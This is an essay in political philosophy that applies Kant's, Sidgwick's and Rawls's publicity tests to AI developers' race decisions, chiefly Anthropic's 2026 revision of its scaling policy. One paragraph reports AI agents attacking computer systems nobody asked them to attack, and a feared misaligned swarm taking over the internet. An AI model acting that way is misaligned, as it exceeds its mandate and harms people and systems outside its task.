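# Hypothetical and Actual Publicity as Tests of Decisions in the AI Race

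## What a publicity test asks, and which AI decisions it can judge

A publicity test judges a decision by whether the people who made it could state the rule behind it to everyone it affects or, in another form of the test, by whether they did. Philosophers have applied such tests mostly to governments and officials. Private companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make decisions of comparable reach, and one from early 2026 shows what each form of the test involves.

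On February 24, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from its own AI. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously tied levels of AI capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and had committed to pausing if it fell short, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry-wide list if other developers don't.

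Could Anthropic have said openly what rule it was following? And did it say so?

In a post that accompanied the new text, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out too ambiguous to prove much, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the strictest safeguards by itself. The post did not list the speed of competitors as a reason, but an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. These public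 statements do not quite match, so we need to settle what Anthropic's rule was before we can judge whether the company could avow it.

### Maxims, and two ways to test them

A publicity test judges a *maxim*, the rule a person or body acts on, stated generally enough to cover similar cases. Two companies might both follow the rule "we match any rival's release date", one because its founders fear a foreign government and the other because its investors want revenue, and the test would treat them alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explicitly reads Kant as requiring only the maxim to be fit for disclosure, not the particular action or the private motive.

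A publicity test leaves room for honest secrets. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. It cuts some passages from the public copies and lists its grounds for doing so: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Readers can therefore dispute those grounds even though they cannot see the missing text.

A company's maxim, the rule it acts on, passes the *hypothetical publicity test* if the company could openly avow it. The company doesn't have to actually tell anyone. In Kant's 1795 version, a maxim fails if announcing it would defeat the actor's own purpose. A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

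*Actual publicity* means disclosing a decision and its reasons to people who can question and contest them. The legal philosopher David Luban and the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in the 1990s that a rule must actually be disclosed, not just be fit for disclosure. A company can do well by the hypothetical standard and badly by the actual one if it never mentions a rule that it could defend before any audience. It can do the reverse if it openly announces a rule that its audience finds appalling.

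Neither test is much use for judging most of an AI company's decisions. The choice of one training method over another, for example, is usually a technical matter that doesn't rest on a rule about other people. The decisions at issue here are *race decisions*, meaning a developer's choices to start, speed up, release, loosen a safeguard or withhold information because of what rivals are doing. Anthropic's switch to stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 was not a race decision, because the company was carrying out its own earlier policy and rivals had little to do with it. Its rewriting of that policy in February 2026 does count, if the definition is stretched a little to include changes made in anticipation of what rivals might do. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet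 arisen".

### The necessity argument

Many race decisions rest on the *necessity argument* that a developer must build dangerous AI because less careful actors would otherwise lead. Its premises are that powerful AI is coming whether or not the developer builds it, that some of the others who would build it are less careful, and that whoever is at the front has the most influence over how safely the technology develops. The conclusion is that the developer should be at the front, even though what it is building is dangerous.

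*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on the most advanced models and brings influence over policy and industry norms. The argument therefore supports selling the technology as well as building it.

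The argument depends on the word "if". For its claim about what is coming, the constitution refers readers to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay in which the company judged that AI might transform the world within about a decade, while admitting that nearly everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong. Progress since then has made the forecast look much less rash. But a forecast of rapid change doesn't show that the change is inevitable, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, flatly denies that anything about the future of AI is. He argues that technologies follow money and that regulation changes where the money is. He attributes the appearance of inevitability to a handful of lightly regulated companies fighting for market share, a fight he says Anthropic is currently winning.

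Karpf's objection defeats only the stronger reading of "coming regardless," that AI will arrive whatever *anyone* does. The companies making that argument help make it true, so they cannot treat it as something they have no part in. The weaker reading, that AI will arrive whatever *one company* does, is much easier to believe. It may be enough to justify a single firm's decision to take part, but it gives no reason to oppose a slowdown that binds everyone.

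The less careful actors that Askell and colleagues have in mind are other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also named governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. The two worries need different remedies, because a national law can restrain a careless domestic company but not a foreign state.

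There is some outside evidence on the company version. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, reports the grades seven experts gave nine developers for their safety practices. Anthropic came first, as its argument requires, but no company scored above a C+ overall, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, and none scored above a C- on preparing for existential risks. The three failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company, so carelessness does not divide between countries in the way that talk of authoritarian powers suggests. The grades are expert judgments based on public material and a company survey, and they are better evidence of how the developers compare than of how safe any of them is.

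Amodei has worked hardest to qualify the last step, from "others are less careful" to "we should lead". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he denied that his company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He described a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that careful practice is possible and the others copy it to keep their recruits and customers. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and reports that those companies then take an interest in it. He also admits that leading speeds up the whole field, though it gives the example more force. His claim that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk therefore depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

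Askell and colleagues do not offer the argument as an excuse. They write that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company takes full responsibility for its actions in the world as it is.

### Three rules to put to the test

A maxim has to be written down before anyone can test it. Three will serve for the race:

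- The **race rule**: "We build what may be catastrophic, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first."
- The **relaxation rule**: "We loosen a promised safeguard when a rival gains ground without it."
- The **concealment rule**: "We present ourselves as open while that helps us, and plan to close later."

No company has adopted these sentences, and some would dispute them. The race rule is the necessity argument turned into a policy. Amodei would want to add a limit, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The relaxation rule covers only safeguards that a company has promised, and it applies only when a rival advances without them. Anthropic would probably prefer a different wording, such as "we commit alone to what we can achieve alone, and to the rest when others do too". It could point out that it kept its protections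 against chemical and biological misuse, and that it says it would strongly consider a pause even where the policy does not require one. The concealment rule concerns what a company tells the public about itself. A developer would be acting on it if it published research to win recruits and goodwill after its leaders had privately settled on a date, or a level of capability, at which publication would end.

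The dispute over wording is a difficulty for any publicity test because the result can depend on how the rule is worded. Anyone would readily announce the rule "We do what is best for humanity," but it would cover nearly any conduct. No business could announce a rule that includes the launch date of an unreleased product, but this does not imply wrongdoing. A fair wording includes whatever made the decision contentious and the reason the company acted on, and omits names and dates. The three rules above are blunt by that standard, but a defender who wants to soften one has to explain what the blunt version gets wrong about the conduct.

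### Who is racing, and who carries the risk

At the end of 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, until recently called xAI. The leading Chinese laboratories include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's list of nine adds the French company Mistral. The companies release models close together. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July issue of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. It also noted that OpenAI had first limited its model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess it, so the companies do not set the pace entirely by themselves. Not all of them defend that pace, either. *Top AI builders are telling us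 plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December.

The three rules fit some of these companies better than others. According to the Future of Life Institute, the five American developers have published safety frameworks, and all but xAI have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. The Chinese laboratories and Mistral have published no full framework, so they have little to relax.

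These private decisions call for public justification because the harm could reach people who choose not to use a chatbot. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and one threshold in its policy concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Yet the company itself weighs the danger against the benefit. Its Risk Reports are meant to give its reasoning on whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks, and its board approves changes to the policy.

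Outsiders have already experienced this on a small scale. During 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei grants that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he thinks this makes it too easy to dismiss. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The estimate is his own, and he offers it in support of a policy he favors. A publicity test can judge the human choices around the attack, such as how tightly to confine the agents and how much haste to allow, but not the attack itself, because nobody at OpenAI decided on it and so there is no maxim of attacking to examine.

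### Openness, advertising and raw data

In philosophy, "publicity" means the opposite of secrecy, whereas in everyday use it means attention, the kind that a company buys or courts. (The philosophical sense can also be the opposite of privacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but privacy is not at issue here.) A company can attract attention without being open. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. Alarming messages can be good advertising too. Karpf observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking up a market of $30 trillion, while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Karpf allows that this does not make the warning insincere. But how much a company says in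 public is a poor guide to its openness, which is better judged by whether people outside can learn the rule it acts on and dispute it.

"Transparency" causes a subtler confusion because the word now suggests that releasing enough documents is sufficient. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a dissertation, shows that the language of transparency became common only in the previous quarter century, and that it brought with it the dubious assumption that disclosure prevents misrule more or less automatically. It opens with an example from the 2016 American election, when the FBI published records of its investigation into Hillary Clinton's handling of classified information, citing transparency. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked for the records that would show why the bureau had recommended no prosecutions over the 2008 financial crisis, a matter of at least equal public interest.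 The FBI had released many pages on Clinton but had never explained why the public should see those files and not the ones on the bankers.

An AI company can do the same with test scores. It can publish hundreds of pages of results on a new model without saying what result would have stopped the release or whether a rival's launch that week affected the date.

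## Kant in 1795: could the rule be announced without defeating itself?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant published *Perpetual Peace* in 1795, the year France made peace with Prussia and with Spain at Basel. The essay takes the form of an imaginary treaty, with articles that states would have to accept to end war permanently. The hypothetical publicity test comes at the end, in the second of two appendices on the conflict between politics and morality.

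In the first appendix, Kant argues against a politician who adjusts morality to suit the powerful and follows three rules: act now and find the justification later, deny whatever goes wrong, and divide your opponents so that you can rule them. Jurists could argue for years over whether a particular act of this kind was lawful, so Kant wanted a test that was easy to apply and would end the argument quickly.

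### The formula

Kant reached the rule by setting aside everything in public law that differs from case to case, such as the actual relations between a ruler and his subjects or between states, which leaves only its form. That form, he argued, is publicity, since justice "can only be conceived as publicly known" and nobody can have a right that justice does not confer. He concluded that actions affecting the rights of others are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicity", and called this the "transcendental formula of public law". "Transcendental" is his technical term for whatever must hold before something is possible at all. Zöller (2024), in *Republicity*, shows that Kant at first used the word only in his theory of knowledge and did not extend it to law and politics until the mid-1790s.

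Suppose a ruler must keep his maxim secret because revealing it would wreck his plan, and he can foresee, without knowing anything about the particular people involved, that all of them would oppose him. Kant reasons that such universal opposition cannot come from anyone's special interests, so it must come from the injustice with which the maxim threatens them all. A maxim's self-defeat is therefore evidence of its injustice rather than the cause of it.

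Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, quotes a version from Kant's drafts that the Kant scholar K. R. Davis finds more illuminating than the printed one. It condemns any maxim that one could not announce "without thereby making it impossible to act on the maxim". The draft mentions only this self-defeat, while the printed text also mentions universal opposition. Announcing a plan may defeat it even if nobody has a just complaint against it, and a plan may succeed even if everybody has reason to oppose it.

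Kant calls the formula "only negative" because passing the test proves nothing. This separates it from the categorical imperative, his general moral rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the formula as the imperative's equivalent in politics, but notes that the imperative settles what is permissible as well as what is not. *Publicity (I)* (2009), a post on a blog about Kant, makes a good objection to calling them equivalents. If they were, one would expect Kant to begin the *Doctrine of Right*, his main work of political philosophy, with the formula. He begins instead with the principle that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law.

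Novak interprets maxims as the agent's motivations, but the encyclopedia's narrower reading, which leaves motives out, fits Kant's examples better. Each example states a course of conduct and the circumstances that supposedly justify it, and none depends on a ruler's private feelings.

The test also does not need a real audience. On Davis's reading, Kant's public consists of rational people who put their own interests aside and consider the common good, whereas a real crowd might cheer an unjust plan. Because this public is imaginary, a ruler can apply the test and tell nobody the result, which Novak rightly finds paradoxical. *Making the Ideal Real* (2016), an article in *Kantian Review*, offers a much more demanding interpretation, on which Kant's moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. Kant certainly valued real openness. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) he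 defended scholars' freedom to argue before the whole reading public, and *Perpetual Peace* condemns secret treaties as a cause of war. But Novak separates those demands from the formula, and the wording supports this. The formula requires a maxim to be *consistent* with publicity but does not require anyone to publish it.

### How an announcement defeats a rule

Kant's first example is rebellion. He argues that a people may not overthrow a tyrant, even though the tyrant suffers no injustice in losing his throne. He imagines the people asking themselves, before they set up a state, whether they would dare to publish their intention to revolt in some circumstances. If they wrote that intention into the founding agreement, they would be claiming lawful power over their ruler, and he would then not be the ruler. The agreement would fail to found a state, which was its purpose. Rebels must therefore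 hide their maxim, but the ruler can openly threaten to execute the ringleaders of any revolt because he has too much power to fear the consequences of saying so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two assumptions in this argument: that a ruler must hold absolute power, and that no state can exist without such a ruler. Anyone who accepts limited government will reject the first. Nineteen years before Kant's essay, the American Declaration of Independence had announced a people's right to abolish a destructive government, and the states that issued it did not dissolve as a result.

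Kant also asks whether a large state may absorb a smaller one that breaks up its territory, if it believes it needs continuous territory to survive. He replies that the large state would have to keep its maxim secret. If the maxim became known, the small states would unite in time to resist or other great powers would contest the territory, and the plan would fail. He takes this as a sign that the maxim is illegitimate, and adds that the smallness of the victim does not make the injustice small. This maxim fails because of how others would react to it, whereas the rebels' maxim fails because it contradicts the project it belongs to.

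Kant discusses two further cases that come closer to the situation of competing AI developers. In one, a state has promised aid or territory to another, but its own survival now depends on breaking the promise. Its ruler claims to hold two roles. As sovereign he answers to nobody, but as the state's highest official he must put the state first, so he may cancel as official what he promised as sovereign. If a state published this maxim, others would avoid alliances with it or band together against it. In the other case, a neighboring power grows so formidable that smaller states consider attacking it before it has harmed them. If they announced this plan, Kant says, they would bring about the evil they feared "even more certainly and quickly", because the great power would strike first.

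### Rules that need an audience

At the end of the appendix, Kant adds an affirmative formula, under which maxims that "stand in need of publicity in order not to fail their end" agree with both right and politics. For example, a state's offer to disarm if its neighbors do the same cannot work unless the neighbors hear it. Kant briefly argues that a maxim that can reach its goal only through publicity must fit the public's general goal, which is happiness, and must also respect the public's rights, because it works by removing distrust. He put off a fuller account to another occasion but never wrote it.

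Scholars disagree about how the two formulas fit together. Novak reports that Domingo García-Marzá sees a possible inconsistency, since the negative formula requires only that a maxim *could* be public, while the affirmative one seems to depend on people's actual approval. Novak also discusses Allen Wood, who thinks that a policy that needs publicity already harmonizes with everyone's ends, and that its makers disclose it to win the support it requires. Zöller combines the formulas into a necessary and sufficient condition of rightful politics, though one that gives assurance in general and not in every case. *How transcendental are Kant’s principles of public law?* (2016), which compares Russian and international readings, favors a moderate view of both formulas as principles about how to make and enforce law.

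Zöller's combination is too strong as a way to sort individual maxims. Many maxims can withstand publicity without needing it, and neither formula determines whether those are just. The affirmative formula also admits some unjust maxims. A tyrant's threat to execute rebels deters only those who have heard of it, so it needs publicity as much as the offer to disarm does. Kant's remark about removing distrust suggests that he was thinking of maxims that need people's confidence, not just their attention. The formula is much more plausible if it is restricted to those maxims.

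### The police raid and the despot

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty over wording with a state that plans an operation against a local mafia. If the maxim includes the date, announcing it would send every mafioso into hiding and make the raid useless, yet nobody would call the raid unjust. If the maxim says only that the police may raid criminal gangs without warning, the state can announce it without loss. Publicity is more likely to defeat a maxim the more specifically it is worded, so the test condemns innocent secrets when the wording is very specific and almost nothing when it is very general. Kant never says how general a maxim should be.

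*A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority* (Skerker 2018) offers one way to narrow the choice, drawn from security work. It distinguishes the general norms of a profession, such as the military rule against attacking indiscriminately, from the tactics that apply them in a particular place. Skerker judges tactics by whether everyone they affect could rationally consent to them, and he finds that many types of security operation can survive disclosure "at a certain level of generality". On this approach, an actor would announce the type of conduct and the reason for it, but not each operation. Skerker also accepts that a relatively small number of permissible operations must stay secret, because disclosure would endanger the people who carry them out or the operation's success, so secrecy by itself is a poor sign of injustice.

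Kant offers no proof that a maxim is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. He calls the principle "indemonstrably certain", like an axiom. David Luban revises it to count self-defeat against a maxim only when the resistance that defeats it has some moral justification, as when small states unite against a conqueror but not when mafiosi flee an announced raid.

The second difficulty is that a ruler with enough power can announce an unjust maxim and still act on it. Kant himself concedes that publicity cannot prove a maxim just, because "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". The ruler who threatens rebels with death passes the test for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass. It also discusses a version of the small state example, with reference to Cuba and Chechnya, in which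 the large state knows that nobody will intervene. The large state could then publish its plan and carry it out anyway.

One might answer that a rational public would condemn the plan whether or not anyone could stop it. That is probably right, but it changes the test. Kant's examples depend on whether a plan would *fail* against opponents who act to protect themselves, and a public of disinterested judges has no armies or alliances. The encyclopedia concludes that self-defeat does not apply to such a public. *Publicity (I)* draws a less sharp contrast between real and ideal publics. It holds that real debates already contain an implicit standard of reasoning, and that a real public that followed it consistently would be an ideal one. This brings the two publics closer together, but it doesn't give the judges any way to stop the despot.

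### Announcing the three rules

To test a company, we identify its maxim and the purpose the maxim serves. We then imagine the company announcing the maxim to everyone whose rights are at stake, and ask whether it could still achieve that purpose. If it could not, we ask whether the people who would prevent it have a fair complaint.

The first rule to test is the race rule, "We build what may be catastrophic, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first." Its purpose is to keep a more careful developer at the front. If a company announced this rule, rivals would resent the description, but they were already competing and would learn nothing that helped them overtake. Some recruits and investors would find the rule attractive. The public might be alarmed and demand regulation, but regulation that applied equally to every developer would serve the company's stated purpose. Only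 a restriction on that one company would defeat it, and the announcement would give legislators a reason not to impose one. The race rule therefore seems to survive being announced, and leaders of AI companies have publicly stated versions of it while continuing to build.

Kant's case of the formidable neighbor gives some reason to doubt that the rule could be announced without defeating itself. The smaller states bring on the attack by announcing that they mean to prevent it. A developer that tells its rivals it will not let them arrive first gives them a reason to hurry, and if they hurry, a careless company may build dangerous AI sooner than it otherwise would have. Amodei's admission that leading speeds up the whole field supports this concern. But the parallel is imperfect, because the developer does not plan to attack anyone, and rivals respond mainly to the models it releases, which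 they can see without reading its statement of principles. On balance, the announcement probably does little extra harm. That conclusion depends on a judgment about how rivals behave, however, and Kant had hoped for a test that would not require one.

People who carry the risk but have no part in the race could fairly complain that the company is gambling with their lives. But Kant's printed text requires opposition to be universal, and here it would not be. Someone who believes that dangerous AI is coming whatever this company does may prefer to have the careful builder in front, while someone who rejects that forecast will object. Both can be rational and disinterested, because they disagree about a fact.

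The test also does not check whether a developer's rivals are in fact less careful. Any developer could announce the race rule, even the three that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the announcement would not defeat itself merely because less careful rivals are hard to find. Kant lists this kind of reasoning, which he calls "probabilism", among the tricks of false politics. It consists of attributing hostile intentions to others, or treating the mere probability that they will become stronger as a legal ground for destroying them. The words "would otherwise" in the race rule rest on a similar forecast, although a company that acts on it tries to outrun its rivals, not destroy them.

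The concealment rule, "We present ourselves as open while that helps us, and plan to close later," does much worse. Its purpose is to gain recruits, goodwill and perhaps donations from people who believe the company is committed to openness. Once the company announces the rule, people know that the openness is temporary and that the company chose it because it was useful. Those who came because they expected it to last will leave or ask for better terms, and others will stop trusting what the company says about itself. Their reaction defeats the rule's purpose, and they have a fair complaint, because the company meant to benefit from a belief it knew was false. The rule fails both Kant's criterion and Luban's stricter version of it.

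A company could easily announce a softer rule than the concealment rule, such as "We publish our research for as long as we judge that safe, and will stop when we no longer do." But a company that says this has given up the concealment, so the new wording describes different conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers courts that aim at social peace but let people believe that they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. Announcing that policy would defeat it. The encyclopedia suggests, however, that an institution could announce a more general maxim, one that permits letting people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever this serves the real goal best. This seems doubtful, because people who learned that an institution followed the general maxim would begin to question each of its professed goals. A company that announced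 it would lose recruits' confidence almost as fast as one that announced the concealment rule.

### A promise with a condition

The relaxation rule, "We loosen a promised safeguard when a rival gains ground without it", passes or fails depending on what the company promised. Suppose it promised the safeguard without conditions, to reassure the public and persuade legislators that they need not act. Had it announced the relaxation rule at the same time, listeners would have understood that the safeguard would last only until a rival gained ground without it, and the promise would have reassured hardly anyone. The rule fails for the same reason as in Kant's very similar case of a state that cancels its promises when its survival is at stake.

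Now suppose the company writes the condition into the promise: "We will keep this safeguard for as long as our main rivals keep theirs." Announcing this promise does not defeat it, because nobody has relied on more than the company offered. The conditional promise may even satisfy the affirmative formula. If it is meant to persuade rivals to adopt the safeguard, it can succeed only when they know about it, as with the offer to disarm.

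The company must still word its promise carefully. Kant accuses politicians of framing treaties in terms they can later interpret to their own advantage, and a condition such as "if competitive circumstances change materially" would allow this. A rival that wants weaker safeguards across the industry also learns from the condition that it can release its competitors from their safeguards by pulling ahead without any of its own. If the promise is meant to raise standards, publishing the condition may therefore weaken it, although the cause would be the rival's conduct and not any deception by the promising company.

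Timing complicates the verdict further. A company might make a firm promise, gain people's trust, and publish the condition only when it wants to use it. By then the announcement does the company little harm, so the rule would seem to pass Kant's test. It is fairer to apply the test to the date of the promise, because that is when other people decided how far to rely on it. This matters for Anthropic's revision of February 2026, since its earlier policy committed it to pause whatever other developers did. If its leaders already intended to give way under pressure, their maxim fails. If they meant the commitment and later changed their minds, they were acting on another rule, perhaps "we revise our promises when the situation turns out differently from what we expected". A company can announce that rule, though doing so makes its future promises somewhat less valuable. Kant's test applies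 to whichever maxim they held, but it can't be used to discover which one that was.

### When nobody can stop the company

A company with a commanding lead would be in the position of Kant's ruler. Suppose it controlled the best models, governments depended on them, and its staff and customers had nowhere comparable to go. It could announce that it would build whatever it liked and accept whatever risk it chose on everyone else's behalf. The announcement would not obstruct its plans, so the maxim would pass the negative formula.

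Power does much less, however, for plans that need other people's belief than for plans that need only their submission. The dominant company still could not announce the concealment rule and keep the benefit of seeming open. It might no longer need that benefit, but then it would drop the rule rather than publish it. The justification for the race rule also weakens as the lead grows. A company a few weeks ahead can plausibly say that careless rivals would otherwise get there first. A company several years ahead could say so just as safely but less plausibly, and the people it was endangering could ask why it did not use the time to slow down.

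Kant did not think that candor by the strong settled whether their conduct was just. He held that politics and morality can agree only within a federation of states that exists to keep the peace, a legal order to which powerful parties also belong. Applied to companies, this suggests that openly avowing the race rule counts as evidence only where legislators, courts, employees or customers could have acted on it. If they understood the rule and let it stand despite having the means to resist it, that is some sign that they found it tolerable. Without those means, their acquiescence is evidence only of the company's strength.

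We could still put the dominant company's rule to the rational public that appears in Kant's formula but not in his examples. Its members cannot obstruct the company, so the question becomes whether people who might lose everything by the plan, and who did not choose it, would have good reason to accept the rule behind it. Asking whether announcing the rule would defeat the plan cannot answer that question, because a strong enough company could announce an unacceptable rule and still carry out its plan.

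## From Sidgwick to Rawls: could everyone know and accept the principle?

Kant treated a ruler's need for secrecy as a sign of injustice. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that secrecy is sometimes what makes an act right. He was working out the implications of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness overall. An act's effects include the example it sets, so if most of the harm in breaking a rule comes from the bad example, a utilitarian may be right to break it in secret but wrong to break it openly.

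Sidgwick saw that this doctrine could do harm, because people who believe that secrecy can excuse an act will find excuses for their own acts. He concluded that the doctrine should also stay comparatively secret. He called a morality that differs in this way from the one everyone learns *esoteric*. The philosopher Bernard Williams labeled it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, and David Luban has called it conspiratorial.

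Sidgwick admitted that his conclusions were paradoxical, but he thought the paradoxes would vanish in a society of only enlightened utilitarians, where nobody could expect others to act on different principles. Adrian Piper doubts this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever utilitarian calculation favored it, people could hardly plan around one another, so even enlightened utilitarians might do better with some secrets.

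### Lying and celibacy

Some exceptions to a moral rule amount to a better rule. Sidgwick imagines a voter who gives a false answer when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie damages no trust that matters, because general distrust of such answers only helps to keep ballots secret. The voter can therefore openly wish that everyone would do the same.

Other exceptions work only while few people make them. Sidgwick observes that an army marching over a bridge might break it, but nobody says that a single traveler tends to destroy it. In later editions, he contrasts two such exceptions, celibacy and lying. Universal celibacy would end the human race, yet society can openly let anyone remain celibate, because the desire to marry is strong and does not weaken when people hear that celibacy is allowed. By contrast, most people are honest largely because of their conviction that lying is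 wrong, and if society announced that anyone may lie who likes, that conviction "must be expected to decay and vanish". Someone who tells an occasional useful lie therefore relies on other people's belief that lying is wrong, and his own reasoning would destroy that belief if he shared it.

An AI developer could be in the liar's position if it secretly skips a safety test because it trusts other companies to keep testing. Disclosing this might end the practice if the others test because they believe no responsible company would skip the test, but it would change little if the law requires them to test. Sidgwick's argument for secrecy is therefore strongest when companies maintain a safeguard only because they believe they should.

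Sidgwick's exception offers much less support for the race rule, "We build what may be catastrophic, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first." The exception requires the agent to believe that few others will do the same, whereas a company acting on the race rule assumes that others are already building. To defend the rule on Sidgwick's terms, the company would have to present it as a better general rule, like the voter's, and would then have no reason to hide it.

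The company might say instead that its own contribution is too small to matter. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss the same problem for climate change in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*. No one person's emissions are necessary or sufficient for the harm, so judging each act by its consequences seems to give no reason to condemn them. Voiron and Puumala ask whether an esoteric morality could help. But a leading AI developer is unlike the single traveler on the bridge because, by Amodei's own account, leading speeds up the whole field.

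Sidgwick also limited the doctrine more than his critics' labels suggest. He thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm overall. In the first edition he adds that an innovator who wants to prove his sincerity should not profit from breaking the rule, because people will almost certainly attribute his conduct to selfishness. He also expected that when a profession relaxes a common moral rule for its own members, it has usually done so for their convenience and not for the community. All of these points count against a company's secret exceptions when they also protect its revenue.

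Being right would not protect such a company from blame either. The first edition allows that statesmen may sometimes achieve great good by breaking faith or lying, but holds that the public should still condemn them, so that others don't do the same in less extreme cases. The seventh edition drops that sentence but keeps a similar one about rebels. Kant had argued that rebellion is wrong because the rebels could not announce their maxim. Sidgwick thought that a rebellion might be morally necessary and that the state should still punish its leaders. On this view, a developer might be right to deceive the public for the public's good, and the public should still punish it.

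### Rawls's publicity condition

The American philosopher John Rawls built the opposite requirement into his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human life but not their own class, talents, values or generation. The principles they may consider must be general (naming no individuals), universal (holding for everyone), able to rank conflicting claims, final (with no higher standard to appeal to) and public.

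The *publicity condition* requires the choosers to assume that everyone will know the principles as well as if they had all agreed to them. Rawls distinguishes this from universality, since everyone in a society might understand and follow a principle without realizing that the others did. Under publicity, each person knows the principle, knows that the others know it, and knows that they know he knows it. Rawls credits the idea to Kant and cites the appendix to *Perpetual Peace* as the only place he knows where Kant expressly discusses it. But Kant tests whether a plan could still work once announced, while Rawls tests whether a principle could serve as the acknowledged charter of a whole society.

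Sidgwick's esoteric morality cannot meet this condition because it works only if most people reject it, but utilitarianism as such can. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) finds it ironic that critics have used publicity against utilitarianism more than against any other theory, although Rawls seems to allow that utilitarianism may satisfy it. Rawls defines utilitarianism as the view that utility is the correct principle for a society's *public* conception of justice, so the version he argues against is already public.

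In Rawls's imagined society, people have this common knowledge. No existing society does, so for a real company the condition is a hypothetical test of whether the rule could belong to such a society, not of whether the company has told anyone about it. The condition applies to principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, economic and social institutions, and not to single decisions. According to Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, principles of justice constrain associations such as churches but do not govern their internal life. They would therefore not govern a laboratory's training schedule, but whether private associations may endanger everyone else is a question about the basic structure.

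### The race rule as a principle for everyone

To apply this test to the race rule, we have to restate one company's policy as a principle for a whole society: "Private firms may impose catastrophic risk on others when they judge their rivals worse." A developer may dislike this wording, but it adds only what follows from letting everyone rely on the rule, which is that each firm decides for itself whether its rivals are worse.

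The principle names no firm, so it is general. But it has trouble meeting the requirement to rank conflicting claims. If two firms each judge the other to be careless, the principle permits both to go ahead and does not settle whose claim is better. Rawls rejects general egoism, the principle that everyone may pursue his own aims as he pleases, for the same reason. Under general egoism, "force and cunning" determine the outcome, as speed and money would in a race.

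Rawls takes an example of this from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Because Matthew minds the noise less, he can threaten it more credibly, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that nobody deserves more evenings for having a stronger threat. Firms that are allowed to race on their own judgment are in a similar position, since the firm least worried about catastrophe has the least reason to hold back.

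A defender could repair the principle by letting an impartial body rank the firms' claims. But the race rule depends on firms acting on their own judgment, and they would no longer be doing so.

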